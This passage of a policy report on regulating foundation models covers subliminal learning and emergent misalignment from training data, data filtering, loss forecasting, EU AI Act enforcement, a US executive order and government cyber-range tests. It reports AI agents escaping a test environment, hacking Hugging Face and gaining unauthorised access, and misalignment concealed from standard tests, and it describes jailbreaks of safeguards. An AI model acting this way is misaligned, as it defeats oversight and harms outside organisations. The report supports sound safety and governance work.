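3. They fine-tune a second model, the "student", on these prompts and answers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it may now favour cats.

Before the third step, the researchers keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers and separators. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), with 10,000 such examples per dataset. In one case, the teacher model favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about animals before fine-tuning, and in up to 50.4% afterwards.

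No check on content would reject any of the 4,000 items in the sample, since a list of numbers cannot incite or discriminate. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, likewise conclude that a standard audit would miss the signal. In some of their experiments, they gave the teacher model its trait by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. The changes that training on the resulting data would make to a model correlated with that pattern. They propose that auditors look for such correlations instead. An auditor would need a model to run the data through and some idea of which trait to look for.

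Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect reliably passes on traits. LoRA, the method in their title, is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that open a conversation. When they left out the standard Qwen instructions that the student had seen in training, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to about 13%.

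An attacker would struggle to rely on an effect this fragile, but LoRA is common, so the problem remains. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The most practical defence is to check where data came from. Transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although later researchers also achieved it between different models by using prompts on a broad range of subjects. A regulator who knows which model generated a dataset can ask how that model behaves. The EU template helps because developers are asked to name the models that generated their synthetic data. China's standard requires collection records even for data that a company produces itself, and these records would also help if they named the model.

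### Emergent misalignment

In another set of experiments, the data do contain a fault that an expert could find, but its effects spread far beyond the subject of the data. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

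The measured size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, and 6% is the fairer estimate.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Answers with subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than answers with obvious ones, and subtle errors are harder to catch by reading the data. Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health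 advice was wrong, but for code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were bad.

Sampling works better on fine-tuning data than against planted documents, because fine-tuning sets are small. A sample of 4,000 covers two thirds of a set of 6,000, and if a quarter of the answers were wrong, the sample would contain about 1,000 wrong answers. For labelled examples that teach a model a task, the Chinese standard also requires the company to check a sample of every batch by hand and redo the batch if it finds inaccurate content. These checks depend on readers who can recognise a security flaw or a wrong dose. It makes sense for them to spend most of their time on data from the end of training, where Wang and colleagues advise developers to concentrate their own checks.

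Someone who finds every flaw in a training dataset still cannot tell how those flaws will affect a particular model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of the training runs that the researchers compared, and three more became misaligned in one of the two. The insecure code was the same each time, so the difference came from the models and from chance in training.

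A system's behaviour also depends on when the developer stops training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 40 steps of training. After eight steps, one of the DeepSeek runs had learned 93% of the task and showed no measurable misalignment, but misalignment appeared later. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. An inspector with the complete dataset but no checkpoints could not have known which version the developer would release.

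In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models and 13 datasets under one procedure, using about 3,200 test items on eight kinds of bad behaviour. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the bad answers cause the change. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong, for instance in how often they deceived or discriminated.

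Diluting bad training data with good data can hide misalignment from standard tests without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, when trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers, appeared well behaved on standard test questions even when much of the mixture was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction about coding to the prompt, misaligned answers reappeared, and they became more frequent as the share of insecure code rose.

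The best argument for examining the training data even when a finished model is available is that the data can help testers decide what to test. A tester who had only this model would probably have passed it, without knowing that it had been trained on insecure code and that the questions should therefore be repeated in a coding context.

### What filtering the data achieves

Data checks can be worthwhile even if they miss some problems. Sixty-seven hours of reading costs very little compared with training a large model, and a company that finds a bad source before training can drop it. Developers can also compare datasets by training small models on them. There is now good experimental evidence that removing a subject from the training data reliably reduces the model's knowledge of it.

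In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering the training data. They measured that knowledge with harmless stand-in questions. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

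Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, chose medicine as the unwanted subject and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Removing tokens worked far better in their largest models, which had 1.8 billion weights. A model trained without those tokens predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger.

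A model trained on filtered data may not stay ignorant of the missing material if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some 300 million tokens of this material, and the models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of reversing the protection from filtering at less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable data.

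Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80, even in the largest model. A regulator could therefore accept filtering as evidence about the model as released, but not about every copy that others later modify.

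Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge harder for an attacker to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and also interrupted training at intervals to push the model away from medical knowledge. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to undo this protection as after filtering alone. An inspector would not find the added protection in the data, because it is part of the training procedure.

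Filtering also does little about a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any large body of text. If they are right, inspecting the data can help establish whether a model knows much virology, but regulators would have to test the trained model to find out whether it is abusive or too willing to help with harmful requests. Their filtered models could also answer questions about the missing biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a chatbot with a search engine may regain much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

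## Can a foundation model's behaviour be predicted before training ends?

Developers of foundation models try to predict how a training run will turn out before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, measure how performance changes with size and data, and extend the curve to the model they plan to build. These forecasts work well for a model's average error, less well for its abilities, and so far poorly for its conduct. A regulator could use them to decide which planned models need attention while there is still time to change them.

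### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting the next token. Researchers measure its error with a number called the loss. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the natural logarithms of these probabilities, and reverse the sign. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 100% would have a loss of zero.

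A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who trained a model called Chinchilla to test their findings:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

- $L$ is the predicted loss on new text.
- $N$ is the number of weights in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on.
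- $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- $A$ and $a$ determine how much error comes from the model's limited size and how fast that error shrinks as the model grows.
- $B$ and $b$ do the same for limited data.

The last five values come from fitting the curve to small training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues published $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $a=0.34$ and $b=0.28$. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

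$$L=1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}\approx1.69+0.083+0.163\approx1.94$$

At this loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. For a model with one billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, the same formula predicts a loss of 2.58, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

The published constants were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from Hoffmann and colleagues' plots and found that the formula fitted them badly. The software that fitted the curve had stopped too early, and Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the results too coarsely. The reported margins of error were also implausible, because margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments and the team probably ran fewer than 500.

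Rounding the exponents matters because they apply to very large numbers. A value of 0.284 for $b$ also rounds to 0.28, but it would lower the predicted loss by 0.017, about as much as doubling the number of weights. A regulator who receives such a forecast should ask for the measurements behind it as well as the formula.

The equation's original constants have been superseded, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the equation as still the basis for forecasts of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text.

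### From average error to abilities

A regulator who knows that a model's loss is 1.94 knows almost nothing about whether the model can break into a computer. Suppose one token in 100,000 belongs to text about security flaws, and the model improves on this subject until its loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 1. Its average loss would drop by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice.

Researchers have tried to close the gap with a second curve, which predicts a model's score on a particular task from its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. The jumps should worry a safety regulator most, because they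 can't be predicted from small models' scores.

Details of the experiment also changed the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, improved steadily in one group's models but went up and down in the other's. The groups had trained on some of the same data, but they used different model designs and a different number of answer options per question.

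The 39% figure comes from one set of experiments, and better methods may raise it. Keeping the training data the same can improve a forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that, among models with the same pretraining data, loss corresponds closely to ability, even if the models differ in size and architecture. Surprises are still possible. If every model acquires some skill at a loss of 2.0, the loss determines the skill exactly, but a developer whose small models all stop at 2.3 will not know to expect it. The finding also means that a developer who changes the data halfway through a run needs a new forecast.

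Choosing between two datasets is easier than predicting a score. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better billion-weight model. With small models of 150 million weights, it did about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the computation needed for the billion-weight models. Eight methods of fitting scaling laws were no more accurate for the same computation.

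Success varied greatly between tasks. For ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, even experiments with a 100,000th of the computation were informative. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only experiments that did better than guessing used partly trained versions of the billion-weight models themselves.

Magnusson and colleagues made better predictions on several tests by recording the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, rather than counting correct answers. If that probability rises from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the model still gets the question wrong, but the recorded probability shows the improvement. Using such measures, they could identify the better dataset from small models more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, with 0.01% of the computation.

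A regulator could ask developers to run safety tests on the small models they already train to compare datasets. The results would give useful early warning about the data. But Magnusson and colleagues tested their models' abilities rather than their behaviour, and their largest model had one-seventieth as many parameters as Chinchilla.

### Forecasts of harmful conduct

Attempts to forecast misbehaviour have concentrated on fine-tuning, where small datasets can have large effects. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, and every question had one bad option. Chen and colleagues counted a failure as emerging if fine-tuning made a model choose the bad options significantly more often, and the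 increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain. A forecaster had to estimate the probability of this before the fine-tuning.

A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged than to one in which it did not. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models that had to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

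Chen and colleagues' own system scored 0.80. It uses a language model to search the dataset for corrupting patterns and rate how strongly and broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure emerged in earlier experiments and how often the model being tested chose bad options before fine-tuning. The test covered new datasets and five models more capable than any used to build the system. A regulator faces much the same situation when a new model is in preparation.

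When failures made up half of the test cases, the system was right 69.7% of the time. In the full test set, failures made up only about 22% of cases, which makes a warning less reliable. If the system is equally accurate for failures and harmless cases, then among 1,000 cases it would flag 153 of the 220 failures and 236 of the 780 harmless ones. A flagged case would have a 39% chance of ending in failure, and an unflagged case an 11% chance. A regulator could use these predictions to decide where to test most thoroughly, but they are not accurate enough to clear a model in advance.

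Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to what a model does in conversation. When Chen and colleagues removed suspicious examples from a real chat dataset before fine-tuning, the resulting models often chose fewer bad options, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error. The forecasts have not yet been tested on pretraining or on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

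*From Data to Behavior* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes forecasting a model's behaviour using its internal activity. The method averages this activity over the planned training data and injects the average into the model while it runs. This may help with data that look harmless, such as the number lists in subliminal learning. But a regulator would need the developer to provide access to the model's internals.

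### Testing checkpoints during training

Once training is under way, a developer can test the model's checkpoints instead of relying on small substitute models. Magnusson and colleagues found that checkpoints from the middle of a run were as reliable for identifying the better dataset as finished models that had used the same amount of computation. Developers save checkpoints anyway, so the only extra work is the testing.

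Such tests are best at catching unwanted knowledge and abilities. If a developer has filtered virology out of the data and a checkpoint still answers virology questions, the filter has failed, and the developer can stop before spending the rest of the budget. Frequent tests can also catch a sudden jump in ability soon after it happens. If an ability appears 60% of the way through a run, a developer who tests after each quarter of the run will find it at 75%.

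A poor score is harder to interpret. During pretraining, a model continues text and doesn't yet follow instructions reliably, so it may fail a question even when it has learned the relevant facts. To reduce this problem, testers can put worked examples in the prompt or briefly fine-tune a copy. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run. This improves the model further, so a trend through the early checkpoints may underestimate the final result. Magnusson and colleagues found that scores from repeated runs of the same training plan could have a standard deviation of as much as two percentage points, so a small rise between checkpoints may be due to chance.

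A model that behaves well at a checkpoint may misbehave after later fine-tuning. The datasets in Chen and colleagues' experiments had only about 1,000 examples. At 500 tokens per example and three passes through the data, a model would process 1.5 million tokens, about a millionth of Chinchilla's training data. Some of these datasets still made models misbehave in ways unrelated to the examples, the emergent misalignment described in the previous section. A developer who tests conduct at a checkpoint therefore has to test it again after every round of fine-tuning.

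Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability stays valid longer than evidence that it behaves well. Fine-tuning may teach a model to refuse questions about viruses, but much of the knowledge stays in the weights, and further fine-tuning by someone else may bring it out again.

All of this requires access to the checkpoints. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, called for outside assessments of training runs.

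### What EU law requires during training

EU law doesn't ask developers to predict conduct before they train a model. It relies on the amount of computation, which a developer can work out from the training plan. Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and estimate the total for a language model as

$$C\approx6ND$$

For Chinchilla, this comes to $6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.4\times10^{12})\approx5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP.

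Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Chinchilla would count as general-purpose, but its training would have needed 17 times as much computation to reach the higher threshold. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens would exceed that threshold, at $3.6\times10^{25}$ FLOP.

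According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Since the developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of data, it will often know before training starts that the model will cross the threshold.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk because it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end if the Commission accepts this argument, but if the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A developer that makes the argument during training has no finished model to show, so it has to rely on small models, checkpoints and extrapolation. Officials should be sceptical of a predicted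 score unless the developer can show that scores on that task have followed a predictable curve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including through adversarial tests designed to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The AI Office can ask for documents on the training process, the data and the computation used.

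The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code developers can use to show they comply with the Act, sets a schedule for these duties. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it carry out lighter evaluations at points they set during development, for example after a certain amount of computation. They carry out a fuller assessment before release and send the AI Office a model report that explains the results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The interim evaluations are valuable because they can prompt a test of a checkpoint while the run can still be changed. But the developer conducts them and has a commercial interest in finishing the run.

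### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for evaluation, and order a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

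The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks on compliance. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. The requests covered security, testing by outsiders and monitoring after release.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

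The hardest cases so far concern models under test. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

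Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model before release. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the office has the legal powers but needs more resources and political backing to use them.

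The Commission's reading fits the notification rule, which would make little sense if every duty began at release. It fits less well with the Commission's strongest sanctions, since a recall cannot stop a model that was never on the market. The Commission partly addresses this problem by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. A model used internally to help run a public chatbot may meet this test, but one that a laboratory is still examining probably doesn't.

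### Is computation a good reason to step in early?

The incidents of 2026 are the best argument for oversight from the start of training. If a regulator waits for the finished product, an unreleased model may already have harmed someone. Early notice also lets officials ask about the data while the developer can still change them, and prepare their own tests. Computation is a suitable basis for early notice because developers can estimate it in advance and officials can check the arithmetic.

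But training computation is a poor measure of risk. In its guidelines, the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and gives the example of a model that uses $10^{24}$ FLOP only to transcribe speech. Even models of the same kind can perform differently after the same amount of computation. A model with 280 billion weights and 350 billion training tokens would use as much computation as Chinchilla, but the 2022 formula predicts a loss of 1.98 for it and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Magnusson and colleagues compared 25 datasets and also found that models trained on different datasets with equal computation differed in quality.

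Training computation is an even worse guide to a model's behaviour, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change that behaviour. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. That threshold is several hundred thousand times the computation needed to fine-tune on a dataset like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Other parts of the Act may still apply to the product, but nobody would learn of the change through the compute rule.

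The objection is decisive against using computation to judge whether a model is safe, but much weaker against using it to decide who must notify the regulator. A developer whose large model proves harmless has paid for a notification and some tests, and it can contest the classification. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious error, and the Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if officials learn about them in time.

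Notifications would be more useful if developers had to include forecasts for specific abilities and a list of the checkpoints they will test. The AI Office could later compare the forecasts with the finished models and learn which kinds of forecast to trust. This evidence would come from models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, whereas the largest runs in *DataDecide* used about $6\times10^{20}$.

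## What do government tests of a finished foundation model show?

Once a training run ends, testers can examine the model itself instead of extrapolating from small models. Government teams in Britain and the United States do this before release for some of the most capable models, if the developer agrees. Their tests have produced good evidence of what finished models can do, but weaker evidence about the product customers get, because the developer adds safeguards and may keep changing the model after testing starts.

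### From first access to release

The developer first chooses a checkpoint and decides which safeguards to leave on. It can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, or add separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers. A tester measuring ability needs a version without either kind, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. The safeguards need to be in place when the tester wants to find out what a member of the public could obtain.

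SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gives an unusually exact timetable in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is not a government body, but a government tester faces the same choices.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions that it is considering for launch |
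| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio received several variants of one checkpoint. One had its biological classifiers turned off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set planned for the public. An early variant without classifiers rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. The variants with full safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the fix restored a backup in case the classifiers failed.

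The test improved the product within three weeks, but SecureBio could not have delayed the release if OpenAI had ignored the finding. Britain's main government tester, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also has no power to delay a release. It is a research organisation inside a ministry and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and later that year published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

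Developers sometimes stop a release themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its next Astra model because the new agent had gone beyond the scope of its tasks, according to Kobie (2026) in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order that sets up the current American scheme (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to create two things.

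One classified government process measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

The other is a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. The developer can then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

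The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order. It could also offer none, because participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials who find something alarming can warn the developer or try to persuade it to wait, but the order gives them no power to block the release.

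A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The scope is also narrow because the benchmark covers only hacking. A model could be exceptionally good at biology without becoming a covered model.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a starting date (Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). An official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc (2026), *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White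 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model on published ones and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what happens after a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". While the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't check even the procedure.

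The Commerce Department has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. The order does not name CAISI. It gives the decision on covered models to the NSA and lists the Commerce Secretary, acting through the head of the standards agency NIST, among the officials to consult. BGR notes that the May draft did not include even this consulting role.

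In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to White House officials. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the story, names the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and describes concerns about its independence. A centre that answers to the people who make AI policy may find it harder to publish an awkward result, though an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has softened one.

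There was also a reported request in September that US agencies test new models before the UK institute does. The order matters when access is short, because if the US agencies used the full 30 days first, the UK institute would have to test in whatever time remained, perhaps on a different version.

### OpenAI's models in a simulated network

The most striking government result so far is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can safely let a model attempt a break-in. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

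AISI's designers left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. Each model was given a single objective, to gain administrative control of the most sensitive part of the network, and had to work out the rest without human help. Zorz (2026) gives the typical time and cost in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
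|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run.

Twelve runs may seem a small number, but twelve successes out of twelve rule out a low success rate. If $p$ is the chance of success in one run, and the runs are independent, the chance of twelve successes is $p^{12}$. This falls to 5% when

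$$p=0.05^{1/12}\approx0.78$$

If the true success rate were below 78%, such a result would therefore occur less than one time in twenty. The calculation applies only to this network under these conditions, so it matters more how closely the conditions resemble those of a real company.

The simulated range differed from a real network in several ways. It had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One of Windows' own defences was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the patches issued since September. There were no cloud services or real users. AISI notes that a small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it's unclear whether the size helped or hindered the models.

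The most important departure from the plan was a configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from such a position, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

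It also calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. This is consistent with the caveats, since the models may be capable of more than they showed on this range and still fail against a company whose staff are watching.

Another test supports the second possibility. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on its simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required the model to avoid detection, the two were almost level, at 52% and 51%. Zero Energy had nobody on duty to detect an attack, so it did not test avoiding detection, the one skill on which Irregular had found almost no progress.

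Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but the model succeeded 11 times out of 11 on AISI's hardened network. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the two teams used different targets. A regulator that relied on either test alone would have had a misleading picture of the model's abilities.

The comparison over time is clearer. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. The results show rapid progress but not its rate, because AISI cannot say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

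### What the result means for the released model

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. OpenAI told The Guardian that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra checks on customers who wanted broader access.

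The result is most relevant to people who can use the model with few restrictions. OpenAI offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists, and its own staff may have similar access. Anyone who stole the weights could also run the model without OpenAI's classifiers.

For everyone else, the risk depends on how well the safeguards work. In its own tests with prompts designed to get round them, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That's a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, five attempts would give

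$$1-0.915^5\approx36\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The true figure could be much lower, or much higher if the attacker finds a trick that always works. The Decoder reported that AISI found such a trick for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, after six hours of work.

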